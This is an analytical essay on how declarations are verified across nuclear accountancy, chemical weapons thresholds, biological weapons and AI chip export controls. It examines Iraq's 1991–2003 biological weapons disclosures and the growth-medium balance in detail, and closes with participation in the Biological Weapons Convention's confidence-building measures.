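# Can declarations verify peaceful biology and permitted AI chip use? Inventories, export controls and monitoring

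## What a declaration can be checked against

Arms control treaties and export controls rely on declarations, which are statements by a state, company or site operator about what it holds, where those things are, who uses them or what they are for. Verification means gathering evidence that does not come from the declarer to judge whether the declaration is true and whether the declarer is following the rule behind it. Inspectors have verified declarations of nuclear material since the 1960s and of industrial chemicals since 1997. Governments now also ask laboratories, chip buyers and data centres for declarations. A difficulty common to all three is that much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted civilian uses and prohibited or restricted ones.

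A company might correctly declare the serial number, address and owner of a 500-litre fermenter, a stirred and heated tank for growing microbes. The tank can grow bacteria for a veterinary vaccine and, after a cleaning, bacteria for a weapon. A data centre operator might correctly declare the same details for an AI accelerator (a processor, usually a graphics processing unit or GPU, built for the arithmetic of AI models). The chip could rank products for an online shop on Monday and help train a model for a military customer on Tuesday. Both declarations would remain true after the change in use. An inspector who visits and finds the serial numbers in order learns that the objects exist and are where they should be, which may be enough to check a rule about possession but helps very little in checking a rule about use.

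### Correctness, completeness and five questions

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should include. An inventory, a declaration that lists countable items such as vials, fermenters or chips, can be correct in every line and still leave out the items in a second building.

Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites until the early 1990s, when undeclared material and activities were discovered in states that had supposedly placed everything under inspection. In 1993 the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes) began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and a model protocol giving inspectors wider powers followed in 1997. The IAEA has since concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and that it cannot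 determine whether the material is still outside its oversight.

Checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking that it is accurate, because inspectors have no list of what was left out. Syria is the clearest recent case. Its former government declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, and a UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. From 2014 onwards the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) knew that the declaration had gaps and could not confirm that it was accurate or complete. Inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions only after a new government had opened sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, as UN News' *Syria* reported. In August 2026 they verified the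 destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Regulators also have to decide what the declaration should be correct and complete about. They may ask any of five questions, and a regime that lets them answer one well may leave them almost unable to answer another.

| Question | The fermenter | The AI chip |
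|---|---|---|
| How many? | Tanks above a certain volume | Chips above a certain performance |
| Where? | Building and room | Data centre, or at least country |
| Who? | Owner and staff | Buyer, operator, and anyone who rents the chip |
| How much activity? | Batches grown, nutrients consumed | Hours run, electricity drawn |
| For what purpose? | Vaccine, industrial enzyme or weapon agent | Shop recommendations or a restricted military model |

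Inspectors can check number and location by visiting a site and counting. To check identity, they need company records, which an owner can arrange to mislead them. They can check activity against meter readings and logs, but the declarer usually keeps these. Purpose depends partly on what people intend, so inspectors have to infer it from all the other evidence.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides export verification in a similar way. End-location verification is meant to ensure that chips stay in authorised places. End-user verification concerns whether those who acquire or access the computing power are legitimate, and end-use verification concerns whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. The scheme has no separate categories for number and activity. That makes sense for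 exports, because the shipping papers already give a quantity and activity matters mainly as a clue to use.

### Why counting works for plutonium

The best-developed method of checking an inventory is nuclear material accountancy, which is bookkeeping with weighing scales. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, records everything that enters and leaves, and measures the stock again at the end. The IAEA writes the balance as

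MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It is the gap between what the books imply and what the operator finds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant making plutonium fuel starts the period with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. The books imply that 130 kg remains, but the plant measures 128.5 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. Powder stuck in pipes and filters, or measurement error, could explain the gap without theft. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects the error in closing a balance to have a standard deviation of about 0.5%. On the 400 kg received, that would be 2 kg, so the 1.5 kg gap is less than one standard deviation.

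To decide how large a gap matters, inspectors use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. In the invented plant, a loss of 8 kg would be four standard deviations, so inspectors would be very unlikely to attribute it to chance. But at a reprocessing plant, where the expected error is 1%, a throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium would give a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator who removed plutonium gradually could hide enough for a bomb within that error, which is one reason inspectors also use seals, cameras and checks between the annual inventories.

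Inspectors also weigh and sample material themselves rather than trusting the operator's figures, and the IAEA matches the shipments one site reports against the receipts another reports. The agency lists known concealment methods, including overstated shipments, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site during the inspection. Similar methods could be used to defeat any inventory. These checks take labour. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The checks also have to be quick, since the agency estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of that uranium within a month. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that a check of Iran's declared stock was overdue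 by that standard (IAEA, 2025).

What makes the method so strong, I would argue on the agency's behalf, is a phrase

 in its definition of diversion. Under the standard agreement, diversion is the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore never have to show what the missing plutonium was for. A state cannot build a bomb from its plutonium and also keep the plutonium in the store, so a question about purpose turns into a question about quantity.

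Equipment is harder to check, even in the nuclear field. An operator can make plutonium by putting undeclared uranium targets in a declared reactor, and the reactor's declared location will still be correct. The fermenter poses the same problem, but misusing the reactor produces plutonium, which inspectors can look for.

### Chemicals: tonnage and a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to an industry with far more sites and far more ordinary products. Its drafters did not try to account for every gram. They sorted chemicals into schedules by danger and commercial use, and set annual quantities above which a plant must declare its activity and, usually higher up, accept inspectors. Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez, in *Biological Controls*, a presentation by three officials of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), give the thresholds:

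| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other discrete organic chemicals, such as acetone | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

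Schedule 2 is instructive because its chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, a plant above the threshold declares how much it produced, processed or consumed. It also declares whether this was for on-site processing, sale, export or another purpose, with the types of product where possible. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. They compare production with the declaration, look for signs of diversion, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They can at least partly check a declared purpose, because a plant that claims to have turned five tonnes of a precursor into dye should have dye, customers and waste consistent with that claim.

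Under this method, nobody routinely inspects plants that stay below the threshold. The method also doesn't eliminate factories that could be converted between weapons and peaceful production. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that five states converted 23 former chemical weapons plants to peaceful purposes, and the OPCW still inspects former production facilities that remain subject to verification.

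### Organisms multiply

A threshold in kilograms makes sense if a kilogram takes effort to accumulate, but a single bacterium could multiply into a kilogram in about a day under ideal conditions. A harmless bacterium has a mass of roughly one picogram, or 10⁻¹² grams, so a kilogram is 10¹⁵ times as much. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, reaching a kilogram takes some 50 doublings, or 25 hours at 30 minutes per doubling. This assumes unlimited nutrients and oxygen, no cell death and no slow start. Real cultures meet none of these conditions, but even if growth took several days, that would hardly help an inspector who visits once a year.

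The accountancy equation stops being useful when the material can multiply, because the increases, X, no longer depend on what the laboratory received. Staff can grow a large culture after the opening count and sterilise it before the closing one, and the equation will still balance. Theft is also hard to detect, because a thief needs only a trace of living material, far less than any measurement error. In effect, the significant quantity is one viable cell. Inspectors can try to account for nutrients, as they did with Iraq's imports of growth medium, but those are dual-use as well.

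Negotiators saw the problem when they tried to draft a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) recalls their objection that a laboratory holding an agent at or below a threshold could exceed it within hours. Revill adds that any list of agents would have gaps as new ones appeared. The number of places is also a difficulty, since some 17,000 institutions published work in biology in 2022 alone, more than ten times the number of sites at which the IAEA works. The protocol talks failed in 2001, and the BWC still has no verification body.

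The treaty's test, set out in Article I, is one of purpose. States may not develop, make, acquire or keep microbes or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from attack, justifies both the type and the amount. The article lists no agents and sets no quantities, so ten litres of a dangerous culture may be lawful in a vaccine plant but unlawful in a building whose owners cannot explain why they need it. Revill calls this an intent-based definition and credits it with keeping the ban up to date with new science, since it automatically covers agents that nobody had imagined in 1972.

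Under a purpose-based definition, an inspector would have to judge whether a site's justification for its holdings is sound. Quantity would still count as evidence, since the inspector could check whether the site holds far more than a vaccine programme of its size would need. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar definition, and its drafters added schedules and thresholds so that inspectors would have something to measure. Nobody has found an equivalent that works for biology, where a small stock can be grown into a large one in 25 hours in a fermenter.

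### Chips stay put and keep no record

Chips are much easier to account for than biological material because they do not multiply, they have serial numbers, and only a few factories make the advanced ones. In IAEA terms they are items, like fuel assemblies, for which the agency expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero. If a data centre received 1,000 chips, shipped none and can show only 990, someone has to explain the missing ten. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "hardware inventory report" modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit. It would cover chips, host processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Counting this hardware is comparatively easy, but Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

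BIS decides which chips belong on such a list using total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is still 16,000, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting speed at low precision. TPP can also be added across chips, so the threshold of 12 million TPP in a 2026 US rule on renting chips remotely corresponds to 750 chips of this kind. But TPP measures capacity, like the volume of a fermenter, and is the same whatever job the chip is running.

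That job, the workload, is usually either training or inference. In training, the chip runs examples through a model, computes how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, repeating this an enormous number of times. In inference, the chip runs a finished model to get outputs, without changing its parameters. Both consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chip can do both.

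Using an AI chip leaves no mark on it, whereas irradiated fuel contains fission products and a chemical reactor has residues in its pipes. The chip's working memory holds data from the last job only until another job overwrites it or the power goes off. A training run produces a file, which the operator can copy to another country and delete from the original machine. If plutonium has been put in a bomb, an inventory will show that it is missing from the store. But a chip that has spent six months on prohibited training is still in its rack, so an inventory will show no discrepancy.

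Inspectors can hope to find only indirect evidence, from electricity use, network traffic and the operator's logs. This evidence mostly helps them estimate how much activity there was, and perhaps tell whether it was training. Even if they correctly identify training, they still do not know its purpose, because training a weather model and training a military one may have similar computing demands.

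### What an exporter has to know

Much of the checking in export licensing happens before the sale. In the United States, an exporter first classifies the item on a control list maintained by BIS. Single-use cultivation chambers, an alternative to steel fermenters, come under code 2B352.b. The exporter then checks whether that code requires a licence for the destination country, and separately whether the end user or end use triggers a licence requirement. If a licence is necessary, the application names the parties and the intended use, and officials approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Their starting point varies from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Some duties depend on what the exporter "knows", which under US regulations includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful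 avoidance of facts. A seller who has a signed end-use statement but ignores obvious signs that it is false may therefore still count as knowing.

The central declaration in this system is the buyer's statement of who will use the item and for what. The chemical treaty offers an early template. For a three-year interim period, states exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members had to obtain a certificate stating the types and quantities, the end use, and the end user's name and address, with a promise of permitted use only and no onward transfer. For AI chips, Avellar suggests that exporters can test such statements by searching corporate filings for concealed owners and by comparing the declared use with the customer's known line of business. Both tests rely on evidence about the customer rather than the chip. A property developer that orders thousands of accelerators for "drug discovery"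 should fail the comparison. A real drug company will pass, but Avellar notes that this kind of screening cannot be used for monitoring after the sale, so the exporter would not learn from it if the company later let someone else use the chips.

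## Iraq's declarations of its biological programme, 1991–2003

In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors tested Iraq's declarations against exporters' records of sales made years before the inspectors arrived.

In resolution 687 of April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision while economic sanctions stayed in force. The resolution gave a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the authority to check the declarations. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time and examine anything they thought relevant. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the inspectors' powers as unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections,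 so future inspectors probably can't expect broader ones.

### What Iraq declared, and when

Iraq changed its account many times. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) and UNSCOM's own reports to the Security Council give this sequence:

| Date | Iraq's declaration |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | No biological weapons or related items |
| May 1991 | A list of sites that worked with microbes or had fermenters |
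| August 1991 | A military research programme at one site, Salman Pak |
| May 1992 | First "full, final and complete disclosure": a small defensive research programme |
| March 1995 | A new disclosure of the same small programme, with ten staff |
| 1 July 1995 | An offensive programme that produced agents but no weapons |
| 4 August 1995 | The July account in writing, as another full disclosure |
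| 17 August 1995 | More agents, more sites, and 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled |
| June 1996 and September 1997 | Two further full disclosures |
| December 2002 | A "currently accurate, full and complete declaration" to UNMOVIC |

The list of May 1991 included all four plants that Iraq later admitted using for the weapons programme, so inspectors knew where they were almost from the start. But Iraq hid what the sites had been used for. Before the first biological team arrived, it had removed records, decontaminated and renovated buildings, reconfigured equipment and prepared cover stories.

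Inspection visits did not correct this. One of the four sites was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which a foreign company had built for civilian use. The weapons programme had taken it over for only a few months in 1990 and early 1991. Inspectors went there repeatedly from September 1991 and recognised that it could make biological agents, but they saw no change to the original design and concluded that it was legitimate. They did not sample its equipment extensively until Iraq had confessed. In October 1991 UNSCOM's chemical inspectors even supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Iraq had presented them as chemical munitions, and nobody yet understood what the black stripes on the casings meant.

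Intelligence was no more successful. Governments gave UNSCOM the names of suspect sites, including some that Iraq had not declared, but according to UNMOVIC none of the sites inspected on these tips belonged to the programme. The tips did not include the vaccine plant or the programme's main factory.

### Al Hakam, the animal-feed factory

Iraq built that factory, Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 km from Baghdad between March and December 1988. It told inspectors that the plant was for vaccines or single-cell protein, which is microbes grown and dried for animal feed. On their first visit, in September 1991, the inspectors noted air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style structures, long distances between areas, signs of hurried construction, equipment brought in from other sites, and a weak economic case for making feed there.

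Each of these oddities had a possible, more ordinary explanation. A country that had just fought an eight-year war with Iran might well put anti-aircraft guns around a factory, and state-run plants can stay open for years even when they are uneconomic. Guards, isolation, secrecy and haste would also all be expected at any sensitive military site, so an inspector who counted them as four separate signs of germ weapons would have overstated the evidence.

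Some evidence also favoured Iraq. One outside laboratory tested samples from the equipment and found no biological warfare agents. Judging by the standards of manufacturers they knew, inspectors assumed that nobody would grow pathogens in a plant with so little biological containment (the barriers that keep dangerous microbes away from staff and surroundings). Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk of contamination. UNMOVIC concluded that the inspection teams had needed people who knew the protein business and could have said whether the plant's design, staffing and budget made sense for it.

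Al Hakam did make animal feed. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* records 4.4 tonnes in the last three months of 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993 and 6.1 tonnes in the first eleven months of 1994. Iraq was planning a new unit to make about 500 tonnes a year, roughly fifty times the 1993 output, and UNMOVIC suspected that the expansion was part of the deception. The plant also made a bacterial pesticide, which farmers disliked. Several people told the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that this work was cover for keeping the equipment and the capability. A declaration in 1993 that Al Hakam produced animal feed was still true, but it covered only the plant's present use, and the inspectors wanted to know what the plant had been built for and what it could go back to.

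By early 1995 UNSCOM had firmer evidence, which it set out that April in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The original design included expensive air filters for the animal house, suited to work with infectious material. Iraq said they were there to stop animal diseases spreading. A potential supplier said that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, they were told that page was lost. Iraq also claimed to have been building one of the world's largest protein plants, but could not produce any public announcement of it.

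UNSCOM also found that Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter, naming a different site and organisation from the ones that received it. I think this is the best single piece of evidence against Al Hakam, because it was a checkable lie about what export officials had asked. It was not proof, because foreign governments had been refusing Iraq export licences for large fermenters since 1988, and a buyer with a civilian project might have lied to get round them. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* quotes Nasir Hindawi, whom it calls the programme's former head, as saying years later that the inspectors "were not fooled". They suspected the truth from 1991 but could not establish it for almost four years.

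### The growth-medium balance

UNSCOM's breakthrough came late in 1994, when it discovered from invoices that an Iraqi purchasing office had imported 39 tonnes of growth medium, according to *New Era Threat*, an article in the journal *Middle East Policy*. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. The office officially belonged to the trade ministry, but in practice it bought for the Technical Research Centre, the security-service body that ran the weapons programme. UNMOVIC later quoted a 1986 directive that made the office the centre's "civilian cover".

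Iraq's explanation was that the office had bought the medium for hospitals and had ordered far too much by mistake. UNSCOM tested this with the nuclear inspectors' accountancy equation, applied to the nutrient instead of the bacteria. The figures in the United Nations note of April 1995 are these:

| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | nearly 39 |
| Declared use by all hospitals, per year | under 0.2 |
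| Found in storage in Iraq | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years. The hospitals would have used at most one tonne in five years, so the order was about 39 times what they could have needed before it expired. The missing 17 tonnes alone would have lasted them at least 85 years.

The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Medium spoils quickly once a container is open, so suppliers normally send it to hospitals in packs of 100 g to 1 kg, but this order came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It left out the types that Iraqi hospitals used most. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept placing its own small orders. It once bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the purchasing office had bought over two tonnes of the same products. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found more large packages, which made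 a one-off mistake hard to believe.

Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all the drums and the paperwork after the Gulf War. None had gone to Baghdad, where there had been no riots. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals, although tonnes of the same medium remained in storage in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

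Site visits could not have exposed this gap. Inspectors who found 22 tonnes of medium in a warehouse would have learned only that Iraq owned a great deal of it, which was consistent with the story of a clerical error. The other 17 tonnes had left nothing to inspect. To know that any was missing, inspectors had to know how much Iraq had bought, and the reliable evidence for that was held abroad, by the firms that had sold it and the governments that UNSCOM asked for help. Foreign suppliers had no part in Iraq's cover story and no reason to alter their records to match it. One supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains, which Iraq flatly denied.

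From the balance, UNSCOM reported only a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the material, and used part of it, to produce agents for weapons. It inferred this by elimination, because the one innocent explanation Iraq had offered was false and the inspectors could think of no other that fitted the quantities.

### The admissions of 1995

Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme in 1995 partly because of the evidence against it and partly because it wanted the sanctions lifted. By March, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing for that. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* (1996) credits the evidence on growth medium with persuading them that Iraq was hiding a major programme, so the tonnes of medium Iraq had not accounted for became an obstacle to sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) relates that in May the deputy prime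 minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to address the biological issue in late June if UNSCOM would declare the chemical and missile files closed and the monitoring system operational. UNSCOM gave a partly favourable report on those subjects. On 1 July Iraq admitted orally that it had run an offensive programme and had produced two agents in quantity at Al Hakam, but denied putting any agent into weapons.

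When inspectors reviewed a draft of the written version later that month, they strongly suspected that Iraq had chosen its figures for agent produced and medium consumed to account for the missing amount. UNSCOM had published that amount in April, so Iraq knew what total it had to reach. A material balance is much weaker evidence once the declarer knows the gap and controls the remaining entries.

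On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its 4 August disclosure and blamed Kamel for hiding the facts. It now admitted to filled bombs and warheads, to further agents, and to using the vaccine plant and another civilian site. On 20 August UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents.

The growth-medium balance helped force Iraq's admission about Al Hakam five weeks before Kamel defected. It did not reveal the weapons or the other two plants, which inspectors learned about only after a quarrel inside the ruling circle led to his defection.

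### A balance that closed too well

After the confession one might have expected the books to come right, since Iraq could now enter the medium it had used to grow agents. On paper they did. The figures are in UNSCOM's report of January 1999, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors circulated to the Security Council: Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. For the four main types of medium together, Iraq's 1997 disclosure adds up as follows:

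| | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 32,160 |
| Used to produce agents | 13,213 |
| Lost or wasted | 923 |
| Left over in 1991 | 18,023 |
| Difference | 1 |

A discrepancy of one kilogram in 32 tonnes is implausibly small. Even with the 0.5% error of a plutonium fuel plant, a typical discrepancy would have been around 160 kg. The account balanced because Iraq had calculated some of the entries. It acknowledged that it had worked out how much growth medium it had used from its own poorly documented estimates of how much agent it had produced. UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen the figure for the largest loss, 705 kg of a single type of medium, to bring the balance to zero. Iraq said thieves had taken most of the 705 kg from a school to which Al Hakam's headquarters had moved during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe no medium had ever been there.

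The other entries were also uncertain. Iraq had omitted at least 600 kg of imports from the declaration. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 22 tonnes of growth medium in 1996, but Iraq had already opened most of the containers of two types, some labels were wrong, and part of the material had probably come from outside the weapons programme. For one type, the inspectors estimated that they had destroyed between 200 and 470 kg, depending on how they read the labels, whereas Iraq's figures implied 625 kg.

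Iraq's old cover story briefly seemed to offer inspectors a way to work out how much growth medium the weapons programme had used. Iraq said that in 1991 it had transferred its remaining medium to the health ministry's supply company, which then drew up false papers showing that the medium already consumed had gone to hospitals in the riot areas. If this was true, the quantity in the papers should have matched the quantity the programme had used. But in July 1998 Iraq said that some of the medium had stayed at Al Hakam, and the figure lost most of its value.

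UNSCOM could still estimate that at least 2,160 kg of growth medium, across the four types, remained unaccounted for. This is far below the 17 tonnes of 1995, largely because it subtracts Iraq's unsupported estimates of what it had used. In March 1998 a panel of 18 experts from 15 countries unanimously found Iraq's disclosure inadequate, and in July another team could not verify Iraq's account of the medium's acquisition, use, loss or destruction.

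### "Unaccounted for" and "exists"

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still held banned items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the resolutions required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify, and because Iraq controlled the most important information. Putting the burden of proof on Iraq was a reasonable rule for deciding when to lift sanctions, but it was not evidence about whether Iraq still held banned items. Over the next four years, several governments treated Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed as evidence that it still held them.

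Inferring a weapon in 2002 from two tonnes of missing medium requires assuming that Iraq used the medium rather than spoiling or losing it, that it used it to grow an agent, that the agent escaped the destruction of 1991, and that somebody stored the agent well enough to survive a decade. The material balance provides evidence about only the first two assumptions, and the evidence about the second is weak.

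UNSCOM's inspectors left in 1998. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, US intelligence told Congress the following year that it had no direct evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, but that, given Iraq's past behaviour, such activity had to be regarded as likely. In September 2002 the US State Department and the British government both cited the unexplained growth medium in their public cases against Iraq. In October the CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated without qualification, among its opening claims, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

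The Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile and no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons programme after 1996. UNMOVIC reviewed the record in 2005 and concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, as Iraq had claimed since 1995.

UNSCOM had nevertheless been right to distrust the accounts. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, Iraq probably produced much more anthrax before 1992 than it ever declared. A former member of the programme told the Group that about 550 kg of the medium that Iraq had listed as "lost" had gone into this undeclared production. No other witness or physical evidence confirmed that figure, but it fits UNSCOM's doubts about the theft from the school. The Group saw only a "very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the extra anthrax until 2003. If the witness was right, it was correct to infer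 undeclared production from the missing medium but wrong to infer that weapons had survived.

The Group also learned that in 1991 programme staff had dumped deactivated anthrax at Radwaniyah, within sight of a presidential palace and surrounded by the barracks of the Special Republican Guard. They left the site out of Iraq's declarations because they were afraid to tell the regime. To the UN, such an omission looked the same as an attempt to hide a weapon. The Group judged that this and similar concealment ruled out any chance that the UN would accept Iraq's account.

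Seed stocks are small starter cultures from which a laboratory can grow any quantity. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for all of Iraq's seed stocks once Iraq had opened the original vials. Iraq had kept some, and the Survey Group found them after the invasion.

### Did the inspections work?

UNMOVIC argued that the inspections had largely worked. With full access and pressure from the Security Council, inspectors exposed a false declaration that Iraq had defended for four years. They saw Al Hakam demolished in 1996 and found no sign that biological weapons work had resumed after 1991. UNMOVIC (2006) added that its monitoring of imports and exports had given a high degree of confidence that Iraq was not diverting dual-use goods. As an inspection body, UNMOVIC had a stake in judging inspections favourably, but the Survey Group, which had no such stake, reached similar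 conclusions about what remained of the programme.

UNMOVIC also claimed that the inspectors' presence had deterred Iraq from starting again, but the biological evidence for this is thinner. Iraq resumed forbidden missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, but nobody has found that it resumed biological weapons work in those years. Something besides inspectors must have been holding it back then, and sanctions and a wrecked economy are the obvious candidates.

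The less favourable reading is that inspectors did not establish whether Iraq still had biological weapons, which was what governments most wanted to know in 2002. UNSCOM could not say, despite seven years of access that no other biological inspectors have had. UNMOVIC resumed inspections with similar powers but had not settled the question when the war began. UNMOVIC warned in its list of lessons that "proving the negative" leads to unending inspections.

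I think both readings are correct, but they describe different tasks. An inspector can refute a declaration with one solid fact that contradicts it, which a foreign supplier's invoice could provide. Confirming that nothing remains requires a complete record, and Iraq had ruined its record in 1991 by secretly destroying its weapons and getting rid of the documents. This kept the programme hidden for four years, but it also left Iraq unable in 2002 to prove a claim that was essentially true. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors to verify the fact. Inspectors accepted their declarations without incident.

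## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Iraq declared its biological programme on the Security Council's orders, to inspectors who could go anywhere. Other members of the BWC fill in forms once a year, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), and nobody visits to check the answers. Members agreed on CBMs in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's laboratories, and they are still the treaty's only formal tool for transparency.

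In an August 2025 briefing, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small UN secretariat, told members that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that they were not designed to assess compliance (United Nations, 2025, transcript). The unit's head was using "declaration" in the treaty sense of a statement that a state is legally bound to make, but CBMs are still declarations in the ordinary sense.

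### What members report

| Form | What the state reports | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: name, place, funding, floor area, kinds of microbe | 1987 |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes: aims, budget, contractors, sites and staff | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1987 |
| C | Policy on publishing research | 1987 |
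| E | Laws and regulations, including those on exports | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 | 1991 |
| G | Plants making licensed vaccines for people: name, place, diseases covered | 1991 |

Members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. They have not changed the forms since then and have made no important changes since 1991, although far more laboratories can now do advanced work.

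The forms cover research much better than production. No form has a line for fermenters, so a state can complete all of them without mentioning a 500-litre tank. Form G comes closest, but it covers only plants that make human vaccines, and states give only each plant's name, its location and the diseases its vaccines target. It would not have covered Iraq's foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, which made vaccine for livestock, or Al Hakam, which was supposedly an animal-feed factory. In 2025 Russia proposed extending form G to animal vaccines, which would cover plants like the first but not the second.

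A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The support unit has noticed that states interpret these boxes differently, so the same tick may mean different things. A reader also can't tell whether a state has no laboratory to declare or the person who filled in the form didn't know about one.

### Who reports, and who reads the reports

Participation was low for decades. It first passed half the membership in 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). It rose to 104 members in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the treaty's 189 members. By mid-August 2025 the support unit had received 102 reports for that year, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

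Much of the rise comes from training. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events for officials from 145 member states, funded largely by voluntary donations, and it warns that participation could fall again if the donations stop. In a late 2024 poll of about 60 of the officials who compile the reports, the largest group, 42%, had been doing the job for only one or two years. Many of these officials have no legal power to demand information from laboratories in their own country, so a gap in a report may mean that a ministry didn't reply to a request.

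States choose whether to publish their reports, and most do not. In 2023, only 31 of the 104 reports were public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a later count from the support unit, in which 74 of 113 states restricted theirs. Academics and campaigners can check only the public ones against published research and company websites.

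Governments can read all of the reports but mostly don't. In the same poll, 29% of officials said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. The sample was small and not representative, but the respondents' job is to handle CBMs, so other officials probably read the reports even less. The support unit counts the reports, but nobody has a mandate to summarise or compare them on behalf of the membership, so any analysis is left to individual states.

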